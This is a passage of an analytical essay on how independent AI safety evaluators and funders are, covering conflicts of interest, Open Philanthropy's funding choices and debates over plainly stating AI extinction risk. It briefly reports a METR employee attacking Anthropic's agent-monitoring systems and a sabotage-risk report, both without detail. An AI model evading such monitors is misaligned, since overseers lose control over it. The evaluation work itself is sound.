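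Other safety groups wanted an inquiry that OpenAI did not control. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which a coalition asked for a government investigation supported by independent auditors. A government might be able to demand documents and would not be limited to the dates the company had chosen.

Redwood depends on a funder much more than on OpenAI. Stan reports that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about twelve times what it spent in 2024. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* took the 2024 spending figure, $2.9 million, from Redwood's tax filing, which also shows that income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its savings, and the fall may mean only that no large grant arrived that year. Even so, Redwood has strong reason to care what Coefficient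 Giving thinks of it.

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices, because the next wave of donations will come from people the companies made rich. This might one day make evaluators reluctant to damage a company's value. But this concern explains little about the Hugging Face investigation, since Redwood already had its grant and a Redwood employee helped publish a damaging account of OpenAI.

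### Proposed remedies

One remedy would be to copy the rules that keep financial auditors independent. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. Stricter rules could bar evaluators from assessing friends, former housemates or recent employers. But few people can do this work, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* concedes that nearly all of them work at or close to the leading companies. Rules strict enough to satisfy Gyges might leave only people who don't understand the models. Evaluators could more easily keep conflicted staff off particular projects, though METR, with about 35 employees by Gyges's count, has few replacements.

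Such rules would also have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluator. Apollo wants fair payment for evaluators, which would free them from relying on a few donors. But if the company under review picks and pays the evaluator, evaluators will compete to be easy to work with. The White House's demand for external auditors creates more work for evaluators but doesn't remove this problem, because the developers hire the auditors.

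A second proposal would let people test models without an invitation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. An evaluator with this protection could publish a harsh report and still keep testing the company's models. Companies object that they can't easily distinguish a researcher who asks a model for help with a cyberattack from a criminal who does the same. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers. The larger limitation is that a safe harbour covers only models that outsiders can already use. It would not have helped anyone study OpenAI's break-in, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype.

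Embedded evaluators would see much more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders permanent access much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for the other companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the right to require some redactions.

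Evaluators working inside a company can notice problems that nobody thought to show them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, and METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. But a company generally wants to hear about holes in its security, and it might be less welcoming to evaluators who found something it did not want to hear. Gyges notes that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of legally required supervision. He also doubts that an organisation as small as METR could keep track of a company with thousands of employees. His most serious objection is to METR's personal ties with Anthropic, and months of working side by side will probably produce more.

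In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a difficulty for all these schemes. She works at METR but was writing for herself, and she thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accountants check a company's books against agreed standards, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an auditor with no conflicts of interest would have to rely on personal judgement. Cotra would rather the evidence were public so that other researchers could debate it.

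Six weeks later her employer published the assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. Anthropic's reason was that full disclosure would help its competitors move faster, which is also the strongest objection to her proposal, particularly for people who want AI development to slow down. METR has tried a compromise when reviewing the companies' own reports. For a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) read the full text and judged each of Anthropic's five redactions. It considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had weighed the public's interest fairly, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. The public still can't see the redacted text, but it can learn that someone outside the company has read it and whether they objected.

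## The field's largest funder and its grantees

A safety organisation can still study publicly available models without an AI company's cooperation, but it may have to close if it loses its main funder. Open Philanthropy supplied more of the field's money than anyone else, most of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, has argued since 2024 that because Moskovitz was concerned for his reputation, grantees learned to avoid saying anything that might embarrass him.

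This accusation combines several claims, some with much better evidence than others. In the table, *documented* means the funder published or confirmed the claim, *first-hand* means someone described what they themselves had done or seen, and *inferred* means someone worked it out from other facts.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures stopped funding several areas in 2024 | Documented |
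| Concern about reputation was one reason | First-hand, from Moskovitz |
| Good Ventures would not fund some right-of-centre AI policy work | Documented |
| Work in an excluded area could cost a group all its funding | First-hand, from Habryka; Moskovitz partly agreed |
| Open Philanthropy tried to restrain people who were explaining AI risk to policymakers | First-hand, from one commenter who named no cases |
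| Open Philanthropy steered people towards evaluations and responsible scaling policies | First-hand, from the same commenter's memory |
| Criticising Anthropic could put a grant at risk | Inferred |
| Grantees softened their warnings to keep their grants | Inferred; one prominent grantee denies feeling any pressure |
| The Center for AI Policy closed because funders disliked its blunt message | Inferred |

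### The 2024 withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving and less than 10 per cent of any one programme. The foundation said it had grown so quickly that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with every cause. It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

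Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the news in *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the forum's *Good Ventures* page dates to 14 June. The announcement did not list the sub-causes that would lose funding. Commenters pieced together a list that included wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

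Moskovitz spent hours answering critics in the comments. Habryka suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna mostly wanted to avoid things that might hurt their public reputation or were "weird" in ways that did other harm. Moskovitz first replied that this was basically right, though he thought the harm fell on the whole effective altruism movement and not only on him. Research on digital minds, for example, made people think that worries about AI were really about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. Moskovitz later withdrew his agreement because he felt readers had misunderstood it, and he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow" description of his reasons. He was also short of energy and attention, and anxious about retribution for his political work that year.

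Reputation was still one of his reasons. He could not get to know every grantee, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise," he wrote. As an example, he said many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. He had funded a group for unrelated work in 2019, and some years later it supported the district attorney. After that, a donor might well prefer to avoid a group entirely than judge its projects one by one.

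Moskovitz refused commenters' requests for more detail about specific decisions because he expected critics to use each new fact against him. He chose to be "less legible instead". This is the clearest case in the episode of concern for reputation making someone less candid, and it involved the funder rather than a grantee.

He also accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. But he was relying on Habryka's account of how other people felt, and those people were apparently Open Philanthropy's own staff, so the remark is weak evidence about what grantees did.

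### What grantees lost

Most of the known losses had little to do with warnings about AI. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures' grants on invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of the group's recent work. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, had promised to support the insect research through 2026. The contributor thought the group had also lost significant money for research on digital minds, but called this estimate speculative.

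Lightcone's case is more relevant here because Habryka considers LessWrong part of the work on AI safety and still lost his funding. He thought the announcement was misleading. He concluded from an email he had received and conversations with others that Good Ventures had drawn up something like a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, rather than a shorter list of priorities. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed that a group working in an excluded area could rarely get funding for its other work, unless the excluded work was a very small part of what it did. Moskovitz did not accept that anyone had lied, but he agreed that he had needed "broad strokes".

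A rule like this can affect what an AI safety organisation publishes. If a group might lose the grant that pays for all its other research by publishing one paper on whether AI systems can suffer, it has a strong reason not to write the paper. On 1 October 2025, however, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to fund work on digital minds.

### Habryka's account of an unspoken rule

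Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, a LessWrong user complained that Open Philanthropy was too close to Anthropic and too reluctant to oppose AI companies. Habryka replied that the problem was broader. He wrote that to get a grant for work on long-term risks, you had to avoid looking like a "PR risk", show "good judgement" in public and not say weird or controversial things. Open Philanthropy would never ask for this openly, he said, because the request could itself cause a scandal. Instead, people who didn't take the hint would "just get less and less funding".

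The absence of any written instruction can't refute an account in which nobody gives instructions. But Habryka also made guesses about who could get money, and some of these have since been tested. He thought that Redwood Research probably could not get a grant, though he was very unsure, and he doubted that FAR.AI could get more money for some of its activities. Redwood later received $36 million from the same funder and FAR.AI received $28.7 million. He put Joe Carlsmith on a list of influential thinkers who could not get funding, at a time when Open Philanthropy was employing Carlsmith to write about AI risk. (Habryka explained that he meant funding for whatever these people thought most important.)

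He was too optimistic about SPARC, a summer programme for talented students. A few months before it lost its funding, he had put the chance of that happening at only 50 per cent. His forecasts were therefore more accurate about the social world around LessWrong than about AI safety research. This fits a funder that wanted distance from a particular community better than one that wanted milder warnings about AI, though Redwood's grant may also reflect a later change of policy.

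Habryka made his claim about Anthropic more cautiously than the rest of his comment. He thought that criticising the company was "slightly risky" for a grantee, especially if the grantee said that Anthropic was harmful or should stop, but that mixing praise with criticism was fine. He added that such criticism was mostly not something Open Philanthropy would "totally freak out about", and that its concern for reputation did more damage elsewhere. He gave no example of a grantee who had lost money for criticising Anthropic.

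He repeated his main argument in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Elizabeth Van Nostrand. He dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024, and explained how a donor's caution might grow as it passed down to applicants. Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions, he said, so a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, not just safe on closer inspection. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided", and Open Philanthropy disputed his account in a written response.

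### Replies from the funder and its grantees

Some readers thought the explanation was more mundane. Open Philanthropy's website listed only two people who made grants for technical AI safety, and one commenter suggested that the field simply had few projects worth funding. Peter Favaloro, who made such grants, said much the same. His team had struggled to hire grantmakers, and when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A shortage of staff would leave both blunt and cautious applicants without money, so we can infer little from a refusal unless we know how similar applicants fared.

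Another commenter accepted that Moskovitz was protecting his political influence and thought he was right to. The commenter considered the presidential election more important for AI safety than most grants to independent researchers. Habryka answered that the funder was hiding this trade-off and so misleading everyone who planned around its money.

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, replied at length after the election in *lukeprog's quick takes*, listing examples of staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. Habryka pointed out that the list wrongly included journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser agreed that Open Philanthropy had never funded them. He called the list a "convenience sample", meaning that a colleague had gathered whatever examples were easy to find. The list shows that grantees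 could criticise the companies, but not how many kept quiet or whether similar groups with other funders were harsher.

Muehlhauser also wrote that criticism of the companies was too rare. A grantmaker who says this in public is unlikely to be enforcing a rule against such criticism. Habryka granted that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with its critics, but he suspected that Good Ventures, which had the money, was less tolerant of people who criticised it or Moskovitz.

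The creator of AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses the companies' safety practices, had a similar impression to Muehlhauser's. In a discussion on *Akash's Shortform*, the creator was "pretty sure" that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the companies. The creator also reported overwhelmingly positive feedback from senior people in AI safety, but admitted that people who disliked the site would have been less likely to say so.

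The most direct denial came from Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood. In 2026 he joined an argument between Rob Bensinger and the blogger Scott Alexander about plain speaking, and wrote that he had "never felt any pressure to play down my concerns" from Open Philanthropy's AI staff. He named Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Carlsmith among the people he meant. None of them still worked there, so his statement is weak evidence of what Moskovitz or Berger wanted after 2023. Redwood is also a major grantee and depends on the funder. On the other hand, he was willing to criticise Anthropic's chief executive harshly in the same comment, calling Dario Amodei's view of the risk of AI takeover "indefensible on the merits".

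Open Philanthropy's staff may also have sounded cautious because they were less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky's message is that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. lukeprog wrote that he had believed something close to this since 2010, that everyone would probably die or lose most of their power if anyone built it under conditions like today's. That was his view before he took other people's opinions into account, which made him more agnostic. He said he differed from Yudkowsky less because of social pressure than because of his view of how confident anyone could be about a technology that nobody understood well.

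This is a first-hand account of his reasons, and there is no particular cause to doubt it. Social pressure could still have affected his views through the people he deferred to. If some of them were understating their fears, he would have sincerely adopted a belief shaped by their caution.

### Right-of-centre policy work

Habryka had also written that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. When another user reposted this in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a commenter, Zach, replied only, "This is false." Habryka objected that this reply appealed to authority and gave no evidence.

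Others did offer evidence. Open Philanthropy funded immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and in 2021 it supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Neither grant concerned AI, and the second came well before the change Habryka was describing. A better example was the Horizon Fellowship, a grantee that places policy fellows in the offices of both parties. Habryka replied that Horizon benefited from avoiding public statements and looking professional, and he thought there was a decent chance that its funding would be in jeopardy if it became more associated with the right.

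lukeprog settled most of the dispute. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not think itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said that the limits were fuzzy and far from what Habryka had described. His team had looked for conservative groups for years and recommended them to other donors, and he was short of promising applicants rather than money. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of such work. The restriction was therefore real, and Habryka had exaggerated it.

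This restricted political association, not warnings about AI risk. A conservative group could warn of human extinction as strongly as it liked and still seek money from Open Philanthropy's other donors. Existing grantees of Good Ventures who wanted to work more closely with Republicans had the most reason to hesitate, since they could not easily tell what the limits were.

### Restraint in talking to policymakers

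Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion, whose main interest was policy, said they had seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain multiple efforts" to explain AI risks to policymakers in a straightforward way. This commenter disagreed with Habryka on several other points and thought a normal amount of networking and tact was good for AI safety.

They expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. They agreed that this was a real problem, because people who understood the most extreme risks often knew little about government, while experienced policy people had often only just begun to think about those risks. They thought Open Philanthropy had usually chosen wrongly, though it had become less obstructive over time. They also described a culture in which people close to the funder were expected to check with others before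 acting or speaking.

If the account is right, Open Philanthropy actively restrained its grantees, rather than leaving them to guess what it would like. But the account doesn't identify an organisation, meeting or date, so nobody can check whether Open Philanthropy objected to the message or, as it would presumably have said, to the people delivering it. Separately, a LessWrong user reported hearing from a few people that the funder had made public advocacy harder for fear of harming Anthropic. This claim is second-hand, and the user also asked whether anyone knew of specific cases.

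The policy commenter also recalled that Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered many people towards evaluations and responsible scaling policies, and attributed this to too much trust in AI companies. The account of the advice is more plausible than the explanation for it. Someone who thought governments were unlikely to act soon might have recommended the same work without trusting the companies, and the commenter allowed that the staff probably had different beliefs about the danger. Even so, the advice could have changed what people in the field said, because everyone who chose evaluations over campaigning then had a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

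### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025 for lack of money. It had asked Congress for a strong law against catastrophic risks from AI. Under its model bill, private auditors would have inspected advanced AI systems, and a small new government office would have checked the audits. The office could have blocked the release of any system whose audit did not satisfy it, and would have had special powers to recruit technical experts. The group focused on Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws, while a new president can easily cancel a predecessor's orders, as happened to Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

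Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the group, argued in a series of posts that the field's funders had their priorities wrong. He thought the main problem in AI policy was developers' bad incentives, which people already understood fairly well but which would take a great deal of political effort to change. He argued that more research would not supply that effort, so funders should immediately move staff and money from research to advocacy. He also took a census of the grantmaking staff at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, and argued that traditional foundations were often much better at choosing individual grants. He had an obvious interest in the conclusion, though that does not make it wrong.

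Open Philanthropy's own statements support him on one point, that it preferred to fund research. Muehlhauser wrote that most of its AI funding had gone to developing talent and basic knowledge rather than to advocating specific measures, because it was very unsure how large the risks were and what would reduce them. He believed that most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and the companies' own safety policies, came from people working behind the scenes for years rather than from "splashy public communications". But a funder with these beliefs would have turned down many advocacy groups even if all its grants could have been secret.

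The group may have failed for other reasons. Funders may have liked advocacy but thought other organisations were better at it, or that the group's staff had too little experience in Washington. The group was also asking for a power to block AI products shortly before Republicans, many of whom opposed new regulation, took control of both houses of Congress. US tax law penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, so some donors would have found this work awkward to support even if they agreed with it. Muehlhauser warned that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy refused an applicant were wrong.

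A comparison with other groups would help separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have made one. If funders were punishing bluntness, experienced advocates with an equally alarming message should also have struggled, while cautious groups with similar staff should have done better. Whatever the reason, the closure was a case of selection, because it removed one of the blunter groups in Washington while research groups carried on.

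### The Anthropic shares and conflicts of interest

Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic gave him a possible financial motive to discourage criticism of the company. When Habryka wrote in 2024, Moskovitz still owned the shares personally. He moved the stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

The transfer removed most of his personal financial interest in Anthropic, because he can no longer spend the proceeds on himself, but the charity will still have more to give away if the shares rise. A holding of $500 million would pay for about half of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. Someone who only wanted more money for AI safety would therefore still have a reason to hope that Anthropic did well. There is no direct evidence that this incentive has affected a grant.

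Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to organisations it funded. In 2017 it disclosed its ties to OpenAI and went ahead with the grant. It seems to have been more careful with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy was not funding ARC because of a conflict of interest between Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. lukeprog replied that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would do so again if ARC needed the money.

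According to Habryka, METR and ARC mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit such conflicts, and so took up a very large share of what other donors were giving. That left less for the rest of the field and made it more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

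## The dispute over plain speaking, 2023 to 2026

People in the field have also argued, without mentioning grants, about whether someone who thinks AI might kill everyone should tell a politician so or recommend a modest measure that the politician might accept. The argument flared up in October 2023, in the summer of 2025 and in April 2026, often among the same few people.

Two public statements in 2023 changed what people could say without seeming eccentric. In March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam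 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed this statement but not the pause letter.

From then on, a researcher who called AI an extinction risk could point out that the people building it agreed, but anyone who said that development should stop could not cite the same support. Much of the later argument was about people who were willing to say that AI was dangerous but not that they wanted it stopped.

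### The accusation of lying

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* in late October 2023. They had talked about a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians. Too many of these people, Leahy and Alfour wrote, reasoned like this:

1. It would be great if progress towards human-level AI stopped, but that won't happen.
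2. So I will argue for something achievable.
3. If I also voice extreme beliefs or ask for the impossible, people will take me less seriously on the achievable thing.
4. So I will be tactical about what I say, without telling outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour called this lying anyway, because it hides beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things". Their main example was responsible scaling policies. They said that many supporters privately thought a saner world would already have stopped, but said so much less loudly than they praised the policies. Outsiders then told Leahy and Alfour that most of the field disagreed with them about stopping. Kuran described this process, in which people who keep quiet make their own view look rare. Leahy and Alfour argued that people who felt trapped by the Overton window were themselves setting it.

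Asking for less than you want is not dishonest in itself. One commenter gave the example of someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. That person misleads people only if they hide their preference for $20.

People who worried about being taken less seriously were predicting how listeners would react, and in 2023 both sides had little more than their own experience to go on. Some people had a different reason for not calling for a stop. According to one commenter, most serious safety people thought that we should shut it all down but can't, and that a failed attempt could make extinction more likely, so they didn't know what to advocate. Someone who reasoned this way would say as little about stopping as someone protecting their reputation, but without hiding anything.

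Most critics objected to the word "lying". One of the essay's authors answered them in *On Lies and Liars*, and complained about a reader who had cited the oath witnesses take in court. The reader argued that leaving something out can't be a lie, because the oath mentions "the whole truth" separately. The oath does suggest that omission differs from lying, but it forbids both.

Leahy and Alfour's definition is hard to apply to a real case. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked about "apocalyptic" risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET, answered that he didn't know. One commenter thought this was misleading at best, if Matheny believed what the commenter expected. Another watched the recording and noticed that Peters had ended by asking how soon such problems might arise, so Matheny may have been honestly unsure about timing. A third objected that two other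 witnesses had just played down apocalyptic risks and Matheny had not contradicted them. None of the three offered evidence of what Matheny believed in private, and without it nobody can tell whether he was hiding his view or was unsure.

Another commenter had interviewed people in and around policy jobs while evaluating a grant. This commenter guessed that many of them would understate the risk of an AI takeover if asked directly, but had "no specific evidence" for this.

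### Replies from supporters of responsible scaling policies

Leahy and Alfour said it would be easy to prove them wrong, because anyone who would stop AI in a saner world could say so in writing. Three prominent supporters of responsible scaling policies did so that month.

Leahy and Alfour had accused Paul Christiano of the "loudest silence", but he had evidently not been hiding how dangerous he thought AI was. The campaign group ControlAI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, had rented a truck that circled Parliament Square in London. It showed a video of Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent and the overall chance of doom at 50 per cent.

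He also published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* on 24 October, and said he had written it the week before because several people had asked for his views. He thought that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately, and that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause covering computer hardware would reduce the risk further than company policies could. But it would be costly and politically difficult, so he didn't want it to be the only option. He also doubted the name "responsible scaling", since people could reasonably complain that a private company running a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not being responsible.

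Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had helped draft his company's policy. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, published ten days before Christiano's post, he called pause advocacy "great" but too vague. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to adopt that condition as a rule. In his reply to Leahy and Alfour, he said he would press a magic button that stopped all progress towards human-level AI for 50 years.

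Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, followed on 27 October with *We're Not Ready*. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 per cent if companies soon built advanced AI using roughly their existing approach. He still preferred responsible scaling policies as a goal, because people who thought the risk small or distant could accept them too. He also feared a badly designed pause, such as a weakly enforced executive order that the next president would cancel. He disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

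These posts are strong evidence that the best-known supporters of the policies were not hiding their beliefs by the end of October 2023, but weaker evidence about the months before. Karnofsky wrote his post because several people had told him it would help if he said openly whether he favoured a pause. He recognised that others might mistake his silence for opposition. Some readers may well have made that mistake before he posted, and this is what Leahy and Alfour were complaining about, even if "lying" was the wrong word.

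The remaining disagreement was about emphasis. One reader of Christiano's post wanted his view of a pause "shouted from the rooftops", because the public would take "responsible scaling" to mean that it was safe to carry on. Hubinger wanted people to shout that the risk was real, but not that a pause would solve it. He argued that climate scientists would have hurt their cause if they had all felt obliged to say that ending capitalism would stop global warming. Another commenter replied that people could say both what would solve the problem and what they thought most achievable, and wanted every such policy and proposal for regulation to include both. This was a good answer, because admitting that a pause would work doesn't commit anyone to campaigning for one.

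The more modest goal also proved harder to achieve than its supporters hoped. At the start of 2025, a reader looking back at Hubinger's post noted that even Anthropic had not yet set out its requirements for the more dangerous models covered by its policy. The reader thought that good policies at most companies, or durable laws to enforce them, were unlikely if powerful AI arrived soon. Hubinger answered that he had always said governments would have to step in. If the modest goal could not be achieved either, people who had moderated their words to protect it had gained less than they expected, though those who openly called for a stop had not got one.

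### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI made a milder charge in 2025. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he accused people who understood the danger, especially in Washington, of cowardice, and disputed their assumption that plain speech damages credibility. He argued that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, but will be more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious worry that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share. If he is right, a group that tries a blunt message timidly will get a bad reaction and wrongly blame the message.

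Soares's best-known anecdote is about a dinner with an elected official. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and thought this could begin within three years.

In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares added that the dinner took place in late 2024. The guests told him afterwards that they were surprised, and they spoke more bluntly at later meetings he attended. This change is more informative than the official's reply, because the guests had learned something about politicians that evening but nothing new about AI. If the dinner made them blunter, they had probably been holding back. However, only Soares has described the dinner, and he said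 he could not share all the details.

He also cited the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he was about to publish with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They had approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Most people he and Yudkowsky could reach through some remote connection also endorsed the book.

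Soares explained how selective this evidence was. Famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey were asked by cold email, and few people contacted this way replied. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some officials praised the book in private, but no member of Congress who had done so would yet endorse it publicly. Soares took this as a sign that there was still work to do, but it also partly supports the people he was criticising, because these politicians liked the message and still seem to have thought that repeating it in public would do them some harm.

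Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, drew opposite lessons from the governor's veto in 2024. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. His friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and concluded that nobody had understood what the bill was for. He asked why people who expected everyone to die would propose annual reports. He accepted that the veto was consistent with both explanations. The book's endorsements later surprised his friend, who still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

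Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was sure that a more restrictive bill would have been less likely to pass, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. Soares answered that he had wanted a different bill, aimed directly at extinction, rather than the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled thinking at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he admitted that his memory might be coloured by hindsight. If the goal was a better debate, the veto doesn't show that his advice was wrong.

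### How common is timidity?

Soares gave examples of statements he considered cowardly only when the speaker thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing, such as "we can all agree" that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. Someone who worries most about bioweapons could say the same words with complete candour, so a transcript alone can't show that a speaker is being timid.

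Several commenters doubted that the problem was as widespread as Soares thought. He had suggested that people sound hesitant in front of officials because they are unsure whether the chance of disaster is 25 or 90 per cent, and forget that they are confident the situation is reckless. Shlegeris said he knew nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for that reason. Another commenter found this implausible, because few people speak with conviction when the stakes feel high. Soares said most people he had heard talking to elected officials did not.

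Some people who sound hesitant may simply disagree with him. A commenter who took the 25 per cent view said they could not honestly say that AI development "should stop" without specifying how, because many ways of stopping it could make matters worse. They compared making such a call to the way Iranian leftists demanded an end to the Shah's regime without foreseeing what would replace it.

Some first-hand evidence also supported Soares. One commenter described people who privately wish that AI development would stop and find the present situation crazy, but tell outsiders that stopping is a naive strategy. Another replied that they had sometimes made this mistake and were trying to say more consistently that they wished people wouldn't build such systems. This account is credible because people rarely admit to this kind of omission, but it comes from one person.

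One researcher agreed with Soares about embarrassment but rejected many of his other views, including that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. The researcher suggested that people find a position they hold with confidence, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it, and state it plainly.

### The exchange of April 2026

The argument became more personal in April 2026, when someone asked Rob Bensinger what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk. Bensinger works on communications at MIRI but speaks for himself in such discussions. He replied on X that effective altruists had brought a habit of being "extremely strategic" about how they presented their opinions. He said that Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" refused to speculate about dangers that nobody could yet observe, and assumed that technical problems could be solved but international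 agreements could not be reached. In his account, they also thought people worried about AI should play down their concerns to gain influence they could use when an important opportunity came.

The third attitude closely resembles that of Morris's honest adviser, who keeps quiet now so that people will listen to her later. Bensinger also made the obvious objection, that such a person will always find a reason to wait a little longer.

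The blogger Scott Alexander answered that it wasn't true. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50 per cent and said he constantly told people that the situation was terrifying. Amodei had said there was a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and had written that humanity needed to wake up. Neither had said that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, but Alexander thought this was because they didn't believe it. He accused MIRI and some campaigners for a pause of trying to sabotage everyone else's strategy, and said he felt like a chump for cooperating with them.

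In 2023, Leahy and Alfour accused the quiet majority of "defecting" by making it harder for others to speak plainly. Alexander later made the same accusation against the plain speakers, for attacking their allies. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong thought Alexander's post was an example of how the field treated people who were open about the risks. Habryka's criticism is only partly fair, because Alexander was angry about the criticism of other safety advocates and said he supported the pause campaign in theory.

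Shlegeris thought both posts were badly confused. He called most of Bensinger's description a strawman and guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours in total discussing these questions with people at Open Philanthropy. He said that Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and their former colleagues had been thinking about unobserved dangers in detail for years, and had been reasonably honest about them in public. But he accepted the first attitude as a reasonable, if simplified, account of Anthropic's position, and thought it somewhat fair to accuse the company of the second. He rejected the third even for Anthropic, and said its leaders did not see themselves as coordinating with other people worried about AI. He conceded that some effective altruists were shy or evasive about their beliefs, but thought this was less true of Open Philanthropy's AI staff than of many others.

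Habryka replied that Bensinger had mainly meant Anthropic's leaders and the current heads of large effective altruist organisations, not the people Shlegeris had named. He also recalled that Cotra used to say things closer to the first and third attitudes, but Shlegeris didn't remember her doing so. Both men asked ChatGPT to search her writing, and they disagreed about whether the results supported Habryka. In one result, she asked people not to share a draft forecast of AI progress too widely, apparently because she worried that a polished report might encourage companies to build AI faster. That is a different motive from wanting to seem respectable. Habryka offered to look for better quotations and was about 75 per cent confident that some existed in writing, but without them the claim about Cotra rests on his memory.

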